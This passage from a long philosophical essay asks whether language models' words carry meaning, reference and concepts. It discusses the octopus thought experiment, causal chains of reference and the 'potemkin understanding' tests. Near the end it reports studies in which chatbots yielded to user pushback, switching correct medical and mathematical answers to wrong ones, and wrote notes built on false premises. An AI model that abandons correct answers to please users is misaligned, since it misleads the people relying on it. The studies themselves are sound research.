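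But text contains far more than a dictionary does. Letters, arguments, recipes and stories show how words are used together, and a learner can pick up something about many words at once without a complete definition of any of them. My formula above would be far too strict for her, because it allows only full understanding or none. This weakens the claim that she can learn nothing, but Partee's objection to meaning postulates applies to sentences too, however many she reads.

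A learner surrounded by text has no horses to point at, but she does have nouns, questions and sentences, so she could learn to apply "noun" to actual nouns. Her starting set of words is therefore not quite empty, though it is a poor one, since nobody could explain a horse using only words about grammar.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) takes a more radical reply from the philosopher William Rapaport. On this view, a person who connects the word "cat" with a cat is connecting two things in her own mind, a representation of the word and a representation of the animal she sees. Perception therefore doesn't take her outside her representations. Rapaport writes that "at best, it widens the circle", and he thinks it is a mistake to expect more.

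Rapaport is right that nobody steps outside her own mind to compare words with things, but people's words can be about cats without this comparison. A cat in front of a child normally causes her to see a cat, and an externalist can say that this connection helps determine what she is thinking about, whether or not she can inspect it. Rapaport's point counts against the demand that a thinker be able to check her words against the bare world. It doesn't show that a learner who has never had contact with cats is in as good a position as one who has.

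### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, revived Harnad's argument for language models. They use "form" for the parts of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

which consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A text contains only expressions, so they argue that a system trained on nothing else lacks the information it would need to learn the relation.

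In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how the second person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in her place. It handles small talk well. When the first person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets away with "Cool idea, great job!", which the second person often said. Then a bear attacks, and the first person asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

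Bender and Koller's story combines two claims. The first is a prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction looks weaker now, since a chatbot in 2026 will readily suggest what to do about a bear. But this doesn't cleanly refute it, because they were writing about systems trained only to predict text, and companies now train chatbots in other ways too, often with images. A chatbot's training text may also include a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages.

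Good answers can come from memory, so every test of this kind calls for caution. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies that its makers had prepared for every possible remark. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, however well it talked. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* takes as its default hypothesis that language models are machines of this sort. It concludes that they can repeat their training text but can also combine patterns from it into something new. If so, they are not like Block's machine, although this doesn't settle whether their words mean anything to them.

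Bender and Koller also claim that form alone can't teach meaning, however well the system performs. By their definition, the training text contains no pairs of expressions and intents. But learners often work out things that their evidence doesn't contain, as a detective works out who committed a murder that nobody saw. The detective already knows what a murder is, though, and Bender and Koller's definition doesn't settle whether a learner with no such knowledge could work out what the messages are about.

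The octopus is also an odd stand-in for a machine. It gets lonely, wants company and deceives someone to get it, so it has intentional states whether or not it understands English. It resembles Harnad's adult with a first language more than his infant, since it knows hunger and danger from its own life in the sea. If Bender and Koller are right about it, the story shows that a creature can produce sentences without understanding the words in them, but it can't show that a machine has no intentional states, because the octopus has them.

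### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

These arguments are still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write, and presents Searle's and Harnad's arguments as the classic case for doubt. In its version of Harnad's argument, symbols must eventually connect to the physical or social world outside language. This allows more kinds of connection than Harnad's original solution, which relied on the senses. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) retells the dictionary story and concludes that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols.

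*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already done the grounding for them. People perceive the world, act in it and, unlike models, are accountable for what they say. The paper also claims that models can only subtract from the grounding people provide, by producing false statements. The argument from partial understanding answers that claim, since Burge's patient also makes false statements. The point about accountability is more serious, because Burge thought the patient's belief was about arthritis partly because the patient was responsible for using the word as others do. It is not obvious what it would mean for a model to have that responsibility.

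On the other side, *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) reads Searle as challenging us to explain how a whole system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols doesn't, rather than as proving that it couldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty for him. If machines came to use language as well as people do in every context, no test could detect the "real" understanding they supposedly lacked, and its absence would make no difference to anything we use language for. This is a good reason to ask Searle's defenders what they are denying, but it doesn't prove that the machines understand, since Block's imaginary machine would also pass every test of conversation.

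The encyclopedia reports that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder defends machine understanding by comparing it to partial understanding in people. She holds that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way that people understand quantum mechanics. Physicists can use the equations to make predictions without deeply understanding why the equations are as they are. The comparison counts against the view that understanding must be complete. But a physicist puzzled by an equation still knows what a laboratory is and can read the dial on a detector, so this is another case in which partial understanding is surrounded by a great deal of ordinary understanding.

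Asking language models whether they understand words does not help answer the question. When someone asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words, it said yes, but when questioned further it said that it did not truly understand meaning. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) includes a similar denial from GPT-4. Both systems learned from text in which people say that computers don't understand, so they could produce these denials whether or not the denials were true.

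## Can a language model borrow the meanings of its words from people?

A model that learns only from text has never encountered a coconut, and in this it is like Bender and Koller's octopus. But people also talk about things they have never encountered, or couldn't recognise if they did. The pupil got the word "synecdoche" from his teacher, and Putnam got "elm" from speakers who knew more about trees than he did. If people can borrow the meanings of words they barely understand, perhaps language models can too.

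A language model acquires its words in roughly the following way. Software cuts a huge collection of text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a number. The model converts each number into a vector, which is a long list of further numbers, and uses the vectors to estimate how likely each possible token is to come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's settings so that the token people actually wrote gets a higher probability. For a passage of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, it tries to reduce

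L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives high probabilities to the real tokens. Developers usually train the model further on sample questions and answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which turns it into a chatbot. In the first and longest stage, the model gets the word "elm" many times but never an elm.

### Luke, Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's words can refer despite this lack of contact. In an example they adapt from Putnam, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

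Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. His one substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. Yet when he says "Peano", he still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this is because the name's history in Luke's community goes back to Peano, not because of Luke's knowledge or experience.

Now suppose that a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and then produces it. A sceptic will say that the model received only a string of symbols, whose shape doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the string also has a history, because people wrote it and used "Peano" to refer to Peano. The name's history can fix what Luke's word refers to without his knowing that history, so the model wouldn't have to know it either.

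They make "no claim to a decisive argument" that models' words do refer. They have argued only that ignorance and isolation don't prevent those words from referring. A model's word refers to Peano if it goes back to him through the right kind of chain, and they call whether it does a tricky question. As evidence that it does, they note that chatbots converse in apparently ordinary ways, which makes the chatbots look closer to Luke than to the ants. They also restrict their claim to words, leaving aside whether the model itself refers to Peano, as Luke does.

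Unlike the ants, Luke uses a word with the right history and means to use it as other people do. Because he has both, his case shows that he can refer to Peano without knowing much about him, but it can't settle whether he could do so without any intention at all.

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, a person who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages, such as "Get me out of here!" and Luke's sentence about Peano. Most people would probably agree that he refers to Peano, so having only text as contact with the world need not prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and like the octopus, he has intentional states before he sends his first message.

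### Joining the chain

Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend to keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but only a minimal one. Luke intends to speak truly, so in one sense he intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If that intention fixed the reference, his word would refer to Gödel rather than Peano. A less demanding intention would be to go along with the community's use of the name, which a child can intend without ever thinking about reference or communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have this intention too.

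Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model doesn't need the intention Kripke describes. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all. He says the intention serves to ensure continuity between how others have used a name and how the new speaker will use it, which excludes cases like the aardvark called Napoleon. People usually achieve this continuity by forming an intention when they first pick up a name. Afterwards they use the name more or less automatically, and Koch thinks it keeps its reference as long as they don't decide to use it differently.

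Koch says the training procedure serves the same purpose for a model. It makes the model's use of words match their use in the texts, which leaves no room for a private decision to use a word for something else. He admits that this depends on how people build language models, since someone could train one to depart from human usage. He also limits his claim to what the words refer to and leaves aside what the model means by them.

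Koch's proposal explains how a name could keep its reference without the machine intending anything. Its weak point is that training matches patterns of words, which does not always preserve reference. If a chatbot invents a historian called Harriet Colville and gives her a plausible list of books, the name fits the patterns of English, but no chain leads from it back to anyone. Even if a real dentist in Leeds has that name, it would be odd to say that the chatbot had told a falsehood about her. So continuity has to hold for a particular use of a name. It plausibly does for "Peano", because the model uses the word as a result of what people wrote about Peano.

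In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin proposed a different way for a system to share people's concepts. One of his conditions, according to Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), is deference to experts. A system that learns that experts don't apply a concept to certain things must be disposed to stop applying it to them too. Butlin thought chatbots could meet his conditions, because they would depend heavily on what people told them in conversation, but he didn't say the same of models that only predict text. Søgaard objects that ordinary training already amounts to deference if we count the writers of the training texts as experts, since it pushes the model towards their use of words.

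Training pushes a language model to agree with whoever writes most, which is different from making it disposed to defer to those who know. If most of the texts used "arthritis" for aches in the thigh, training would push the model towards that mistake and away from the doctors' usage. The model might still learn from other texts that doctors disagree, and that people consult doctors about such things.

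Another possibility is that models depend on an existing language without having to add to it. Gareth Evans distinguished the *producers* of a naming practice, who can recognise the person named and supply new information about him, from its *consumers*, who only pass on what they have heard. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model might be a consumer of every word it uses. This would explain why its words could refer and why its position differs so much from ours, since each of us is a producer for at least some names. But Evans, too, thought that a speaker has to intend to take part in the practice, so anyone who applies his distinction to models has to drop or replace that condition.

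The intention could also come from the people who build the model. An engineer who sets up a speaking clock intends it to announce the time, so its "three seventeen" means 3.17, even though she never thought about that minute. Similarly, developers intend their chatbot to use English words as English speakers do, including names the developers have never heard. On this view, the chatbot's words have derivative reference, like those in a printed sentence. This is an easy way to explain how the output can be meaningful, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot thinks about Peano.

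### The case for saying that the output is meaningless

The opposite conclusion comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kinds of intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of these kinds.
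3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this, so her listeners naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even against the most obvious interpretation. They give similar examples with pronouns and with words like "tall". A five-year-old boy may be tall for his age but short for a human being, and the speaker's intention determines which comparison she is making.

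They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters has meaning only by convention, and many sets of conventions are possible. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so Sita's intention is needed to settle which she is speaking. She can't mean whatever she likes, because she also needs some reason to think her audience will understand her.

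The intentions they have in mind can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to put them into words or have the concept of a convention. It is enough that a thought containing the concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". They treat deference the same way. In their version of Luke's case, Lucy reads on a website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She defers to the website's writer because she acquired a concept from reading the page and is disposed to use the name "Peano" to express thoughts containing that concept. If she later gave the name to an aardvark, explaining that use would require a second concept.

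For the second premise, they give several reasons why models lack even implicit intentions of this sort:

- Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, so information about what the units of the language are gets lost at the start.
- A model of the same design can learn from images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they represent words.
- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any beliefs a model had would be about which tokens go together.
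- When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers a subway route and says so, whereas a model calculates probabilities and picks a token partly at random.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. This is true of the vector a model starts with, but not of the later ones. A transformer, the usual design, repeatedly changes each vector based on the words around it. Mandelkern and Linzen cite 2019 work by Coenen and colleagues, who found that in a model called BERT, the later vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. This removes the reason Hattiangadi and Schoubye give for thinking that nothing inside the model could distinguish the senses, though it doesn't show that the model intends one of them.

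Their point about training is also weaker than it looks. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but it doesn't follow that animals have beliefs only about offspring. A procedure that selects for one thing can produce other kinds of abilities if they help. Søgaard argues that this happens with language models because they are too small to memorise most of their training text and need better ways to predict it. This doesn't establish whether any of these abilities involve concepts like Lucy's. If they do, a model could meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's very light condition for deference. The second premise therefore depends more on what happens inside models than on what they were trained to do.

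The first premise faces a different difficulty, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. They explain that the copy preserves the meaning that Carson's intentions gave the original. If so, a machine can produce a meaningful string without having intentions, as long as the meaning comes from somebody's intentions and the process preserves it. This is close to what Koch says about names. The disagreement is over whether a model that writes new sentences preserves meaning the way a photocopier does.

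Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that a model copies individual words and combines them in ways that causally depend on whether the result is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on this community's writings would end up with the same settings as one trained on English and give the same replies. They conclude that models respond to patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

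This answer may work against Lederman and Mahowald, but it shouldn't trouble an externalist about reference. Oscar and Twin Oscar are also alike inside, and their words still apply to different metals. An externalist would expect the model in the English* community to be just like ours but to have words that refer to different things. Borrowing a reference means keeping it the same as the source's, which a borrower can do without being able to detect what it is.

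Any account of a model's words that does without intentions still has to explain how ambiguity is resolved. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the name refers to whoever is the main source of the information in the training data, then when a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the name may refer to a famous boxer. A better answer is that the chatbot's use of the name traces back to the customer, who supplied it in the conversation. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise think that the surrounding words can usually settle whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but this can't happen if a model has no intentions. Some sentences will then have no settled meaning because the context leaves them ambiguous, but this doesn't show that all of a model's sentences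 lack meaning.

If the output were meaningless, we would need to explain why it is so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give it an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, we take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but it is less clear why pretending should so often lead them to the truth, unless the words have kept some connection with what people who knew about bats wrote.

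### Is a history enough?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Mandelkern and Linzen as denying that intentions play any role in reference, although Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether some minimal intention is necessary. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag makes the more careful criticism that they make it look too easy for a model to borrow reference from people. He criticizes the view he calls *naïve externalism*, that a word gets its reference from its history. He points out that when Kripke described how a name passes from one speaker to the next, he avoided causal language and wrote of an intention instead.

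He tests this view with Putnam's example. A good explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and not to XYZ has to cite a difference between the two. The history of the word provides one, since people on Earth used "water" around H₂O and never around XYZ. But that history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every molecule of water contains an oxygen atom, so oxygen was present whenever H₂O was.

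Deference to experts such as chemists doesn't easily explain what ordinary speakers mean by "water". Chemists use the word for pure samples of H₂O and never for pure samples of oxygen, but they also use it for drinking water, which isn't pure. Ordinary speakers would therefore have to defer only to chemists' scientific usage, and even that varies. A chemist who needs a warm bath for a reaction is less strict about what counts as water than one who is measuring the effects of different isotopes. A naïve externalist would have to explain, without mentioning anyone's beliefs or intentions, how ordinary speakers defer to exactly the right uses.

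Ostertag has found a real gap, but it concerns how "water" first got its reference. Putnam filled it with what people mean when they point to a glass and say "this liquid". The oxygen in the glass is not a liquid, so their intention rules it out as the referent. Once these speakers have fixed the word's reference, later borrowers don't have to fix it again. Luke, for example, doesn't need to decide whether "Peano" refers to a man or to the man's beard. A language model is at most a borrower, so Ostertag's example shows only that somebody must have had suitable intentions, not that the model must.

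Ostertag concludes that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can intend to refer as others do, or if reference doesn't require deference. He doubts both conditions. Cappelen and Deutsch defend the second, because they hold that experts don't settle what other people's words apply to. In 2021, Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that theories of reference built around human psychology are too narrow for machines, and proposed that a system can refer to the dominant source of a body of information in its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that effects don't generally represent their causes, so a vector isn't about Peano just because it comes from him. Their demand for more detail is fair, since a scar comes from a knife without referring to it. However, the word "Peano", unlike a scar, was already a name before the model received it.

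Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position in 2024. They grant that the argument works for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but deny that it generalises to the rest of language. This restriction is reasonable, because a chain of uses back to the thing named is a good model for "Peano", and perhaps for "elm", but nobody fixed the meaning of "although" or "three" by pointing at something. The restriction matters less for a word like "arthritis", which has no single bearer either, because Burge's argument relied on the community's conventions rather than a chain back to a sample.

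### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard sorts the participants in this debate by whether they think models have *inferential semantics*, *referential semantics* or both. These categories follow Marconi's distinction between two kinds of competence. He also asks whether reference would come from inside a model, through the structure it has learned, or from outside, through its place in a chain of communication.

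| Position | Relations between words | Reference | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | Searle, Bender and Koller |
| 2 | yes | no | Rapaport, Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | yes | yes, from internal structure | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4 | yes | yes, from chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever, Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch |
| 5 | yes | only for chatbots | Butlin |
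| 6 | yes | yes, from both sources | Søgaard now |

The table overstates Mandelkern and Linzen's commitment, since they argue only that the fourth position is possible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who belong in the first row, hold that even "and" is meaningless in a model's output. A model may follow the rule for inferring "A" from "A and B", but an electrical switch can have the same structure, and the rule is about conjunction only if "A" and "B" already mean something.

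Søgaard argues against the fifth position with two copies of a model. Copy A has only been trained to predict text. Developers put copy B through the further training that produces chatbots, but it is already so good at conversation that none of its parameters change. Søgaard says Butlin's view implies that B understands language and A does not, even though they are identical. If people then copied both models repeatedly, only the descendants of B would understand anything, which Søgaard finds absurd.

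An externalist can accept most of it, as with the two Oscars. Luke's message and the ants' trail could have the same shape, though only Luke's message means anything. It sounds absurd that B *understands* English while its exact duplicate does not, because we normally think of understanding as an ability, and duplicates have the same abilities. The example counts against using a model's history to test whether it understands, but leaves open whether that history can give its words a reference.

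The same reply applies to Søgaard's objection that the fourth position is too permissive. He imagines a model that has learned from its training only that capital letters often follow full stops. The model is causally connected to people's texts, but nobody would say that it understands language. Defenders of the fourth position could agree and still ask whether a name in its output refers. They would have to say more about what kind of causal chain reference requires, since such a model would produce "Peano" only by accident.

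### Does COREF mean square by "square"?

This debate predates today's language models. In the mid-2000s, researchers worked with COREF, a dialogue system that identified simple coloured shapes on a screen in conversation with a person. David DeVault, Iris Oved and Matthew Stone discussed such systems in their 2006 paper *Societal Grounding Is Essential to Meaningful Language Use*. COREF used a classifier to apply "square" to shapes, which gave it a connection with the world that a text-only model lacks. But the classifier also accepted shapes that were nearly square. Suppose it accepts a rectangle 100 units wide and 97 high. When COREF calls this rectangle "square", has it made a mistake about squares, or has it correctly applied a word that, for COREF, means roughly square?

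If the classifier alone determined what the word meant, COREF couldn't be wrong about the rectangle. Its word would apply to whatever the classifier accepts, like the coarse concept that covers both aluminium and molybdenum. But a person looking at the screen might also accept the rectangle, and nobody would conclude that her word "square" means roughly square. Unlike COREF, she treats her eyesight as fallible and lets a ruler or a geometry book settle whether the shape is square. If someone tells her that the sides are unequal, she can measure them, and she will then say that she was wrong.

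COREF would need something similar before we had reason to credit it with the concept of a square. If a user told it "that isn't a square, it's slightly too wide", it would have to treat the remark as information about squares, withdraw its claim, and become more careful about similar shapes. If a programmer instead noticed the error and replaced the classifier, that would show that the *programmer* holds the word to the public standard. It would give us a reason to say that "square" on COREF's screen means square, because its makers and users intend it to, but no reason to say that COREF intends anything.

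DeVault, Oved and Stone held that connecting words to sensors is not enough for meaning, and that a system must also learn what its words mean by interacting with other speakers. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the three thought that externalism did not support reference in the systems of that time but could in principle apply to machines. A current chatbot has almost the opposite strengths, since it can explain that a square has four equal sides and will discuss a correction at length. It is therefore important to know how such systems respond to correction.

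### Yielding to the doctor, but not to just anyone

Burge's patient gives up his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh because a doctor objects. If a stranger on a bus had told him that arthritis occurs only in the ears, he would probably have kept his belief. His deference is evidence that he means to use the word properly, partly because it is selective. A speaker who accepted every correction would not be following the community's standard, because his use of the word would depend on whoever corrected him last.

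Experiments suggest that language models often accept corrections they should reject. In *SycEval*, Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put questions in mathematics and medicine to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then disputed the answers, arguing for a wrong answer when the chatbot had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The chatbots accepted the objection in 58.2% of cases. They changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. Only answers that started out right could get worse, so the failure rate among those was higher than 14.7%.

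The researchers also varied the objections. Some only said that the answer was wrong, while others included a citation. Objections with a citation caused the most changes from right to wrong. The patient behaves similarly in one respect. He gives more weight to a doctor than to a stranger because of signs such as her job and the surgery where she works, so an impostor in a white coat could fool him. But the chatbots already had the correct answer, and a citation was sometimes enough to make them abandon it.

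In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Shan Chen, Mingye Gao and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to word meaning. They gave five models requests that treated two names for one drug as names for different drugs. For example, they might tell a model that Tylenol has new side effects and ask it for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. The models complied in up to 100% of cases, even though they had the knowledge to see that the requests made no sense. They refused more often when told that they could refuse and that they should recall the facts first.

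These results show that a chatbot's reply of "you're right, I was wrong" is poor evidence of deference, because it gives the same reply to people who are wrong. They don't show that the models had lost the meaning of "Tylenol", since an employee who is eager to please might write the same note without thinking, and people also give in to confident objections. Most of the questions in *SycEval* were about facts rather than words, and the models in both studies are now old, so newer ones may do better. A more direct test would have a doctor, a fellow patient and a child each tell a chatbot where arthritis can occur, sometimes truly and sometimes falsely. If the chatbot's deference were like the patient's, it would yield more readily to the doctor, but would show some resistance when even the doctor contradicted everything else it had learned about the disease.

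A correction also lasts longer for the patient than for a chatbot. The patient leaves the doctor's office with a better grasp of "arthritis" and keeps it. Koch notes that most current models don't add users' messages to their training data, so a reference that a chatbot picks up in a conversation is restricted to that conversation. The chatbot may use a corrected word consistently until the conversation ends, but the next user starts with the same uncorrected model, including any error about arthritis.

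### Meaning, reference and understanding

Deference isn't necessary for a word to be meaningful. A photocopy of a page about Peano is meaningful, and the name on it refers to him, but the photocopier defers to nobody and understands nothing. A word can also be meaningful without referring, since "phlogiston does not exist" is meaningful and true. Mandelkern and Linzen say nearly everyone agrees that meaning requires reference, but that can't hold for every word. And Luke refers to Peano and has a belief about him while understanding very little about who Peano was.

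An argument for one of these results therefore doesn't support the others. Koch argues that the names in a chatbot's answers refer to the same people as ours do, but he assumes that models have no mental states, so his argument, even if it succeeds, is no evidence that they have any. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the answers have no literal meaning. Even if they are right, a model might still have internal states that represent something, and they consider the possibility that it has beliefs about tokens.

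Meaningful output is the easiest of the three to accept, because the meaning can come from the intentions of the people who wrote the training text, built the system and use it. Reference is plausible for names and many ordinary nouns if the chain back to earlier speakers requires no intention in the model, or only a minimal one that the model has. The model doesn't need to understand the words in either case. When a chatbot writes that elms lose their leaves in winter, the sentence can be about elms, and true, even if the chatbot believes nothing about trees.

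## Do language models have concepts of their own, and how do they differ from human ones?

When a chatbot writes that elms lose their leaves in winter, its word "elm" may refer to elms because of the people it learned the word from. We can still ask, as we did about the woman with the pan, what concept the speaker has in mind. For a chatbot, this means asking whether its word "elm" or "aluminium" expresses anything inside the model. If it does, what it expresses might match the word's conventional meaning, be coarser, or differ in some other way.

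We had to rely on what people say and do, but researchers can also record the numbers a language model calculates while it processes a sentence, change some of them, and see how its answer changes. To interpret the results, they need some idea of what would count as a concept in a system that has learned mostly from text.

### Concepts as roles

According to *conceptual-role theories*, a concept's identity depends on its links to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or bigger than a house, or sell them only online, and they would still be stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "postage stamp" therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery".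 When credit cards gave people a new way to pay, everyone could see at once that they could use the cards to buy stamps.

Physics provides another example. The equation

f = m · a

is not exactly a definition of force, but it describes how force, mass and acceleration are related. Most people can't say much about what forces and masses ultimately are, yet their thoughts about the equation are not meaningless.

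On this view, whether a model has concepts depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the fact that a model learned to predict text doesn't settle the matter by itself. They think text contains evidence about conceptual roles because people's concepts helped to produce it, much as the moon's movements contain evidence about gravity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar proposal by Pavlick (2023), who thinks researchers should study models' internal representations and not rely on thought experiments alone. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

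The main objection is that links between concepts don't reach the world. Bender and Koller's octopus may know that "coconut" goes with "palm" and "milk", but this won't help it find a coconut. A little logic shows that adding more links doesn't remove the difficulty. Let π be a rule that swaps one coconut on the island with one teapot in Leeds and leaves everything else alone. We reinterpret every name a so that it stands for π(a), and every predicate F so that it applies to π(x) whenever it used to apply to x. Then

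F(a) is true on the old interpretation ↔ F(a) is true on the new one.

If we treat relations in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value and all its links to other sentences, but "coconut" now applies to a teapot. Putnam used arguments of this kind in the 1980s.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning doesn't always require reference. Nobody can point to the referent of "justice", and "perpetual motion machine" has no possible referent, but people understand both expressions. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role. The octopus lacks that part for "coconut" but has other parts, just as people who can't identify water by its chemical composition still know a lot about it.

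This works well for "justice" but less well for "aluminium", because Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same links between their concepts, but their word "aluminium" applies to different metals. If reference is part of a word's conceptual role, that role must depend on something outside the speaker as well as on links between internal states.

Although the swap of the coconut and the teapot is still logically possible, a learner that has a detailed grasp of how words relate to one another may need very little contact with the world to connect them to the right things. Abdou and colleagues (2021), cited by Piantadosi and Hill, found that a model trained on text had recovered much of the way colours are arranged by similarity. Patel and Pavlick found that a few examples linking words to real things were enough for models to match their own structure to the world's, much as two landmarks can be enough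 to match an unlabelled map to a town.

Conceptual-role theories also have to say which links between concepts matter. If they all do, two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful have different concepts of a seal, and a model acquires a new concept whenever it learns a new fact. Piantadosi and Hill say instead that concepts grow richer, as the concept of water did when people discovered that water is H₂O. They think people even revised what the word "water" referred to. Putnam would reject that claim about reference, since he held that the word had applied to H₂O all along. If concepts can match more or less closely, experiments can measure how closely a model's concepts match ours.

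### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They started from the reason a short exam can tell us whether a person understands something, which is that people's misunderstandings follow a few patterns. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F the set of interpretations people might have. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if, for every f in F,

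f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S → f = f*.

A person who answers all the questions in S correctly must have understood the concept. But a model's interpretation may fall outside F, the set of human interpretations, so the model could answer everything in S correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. This failure is called a *potemkin*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to judge examples, write its own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

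The models failed about 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. They misjudged examples a little over a quarter of the time; the reported failure rate of 0.55 is on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

The experiment assumes that people who can define a concept can usually apply it. The pupil in Recanati's example makes this doubtful, because he could memorise a definition of "synecdoche" in a minute and still be unable to find one in Cicero. Mancoridis and colleagues recognise the problem and also required models to judge some examples correctly before counting them as having passed. This improved the models' performance on further examples only modestly. They respond to the worry that people might find the tasks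 just as hard by giving examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Giving people the same questions would be more convincing, especially for the psychology questions, where experts had to decide which biases were present in posts from an online forum.

A model that misapplies "slant rhyme" might have a consistent but unusual concept, as Crane thinks the arthritis patient has, or it might apply the word in conflicting ways. A further test looked for such conflicts, so it matters more for whether a model has a concept of its own. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. On a scale where 0 means no conflict and 1 means random guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so both contradicted themselves almost a third of the time.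 DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, and o3-mini, added for this test, scored 0.03.

A coarse concept doesn't explain GPT-4o's answers, because a speaker who has one should apply it the same way when giving examples as when judging them. DeepSeek-R1 seems closer to having a settled misconception, since it rarely contradicted itself but failed about half of the editing tasks. This is only suggestive, because a model's own examples may be easier than the ones experts choose.

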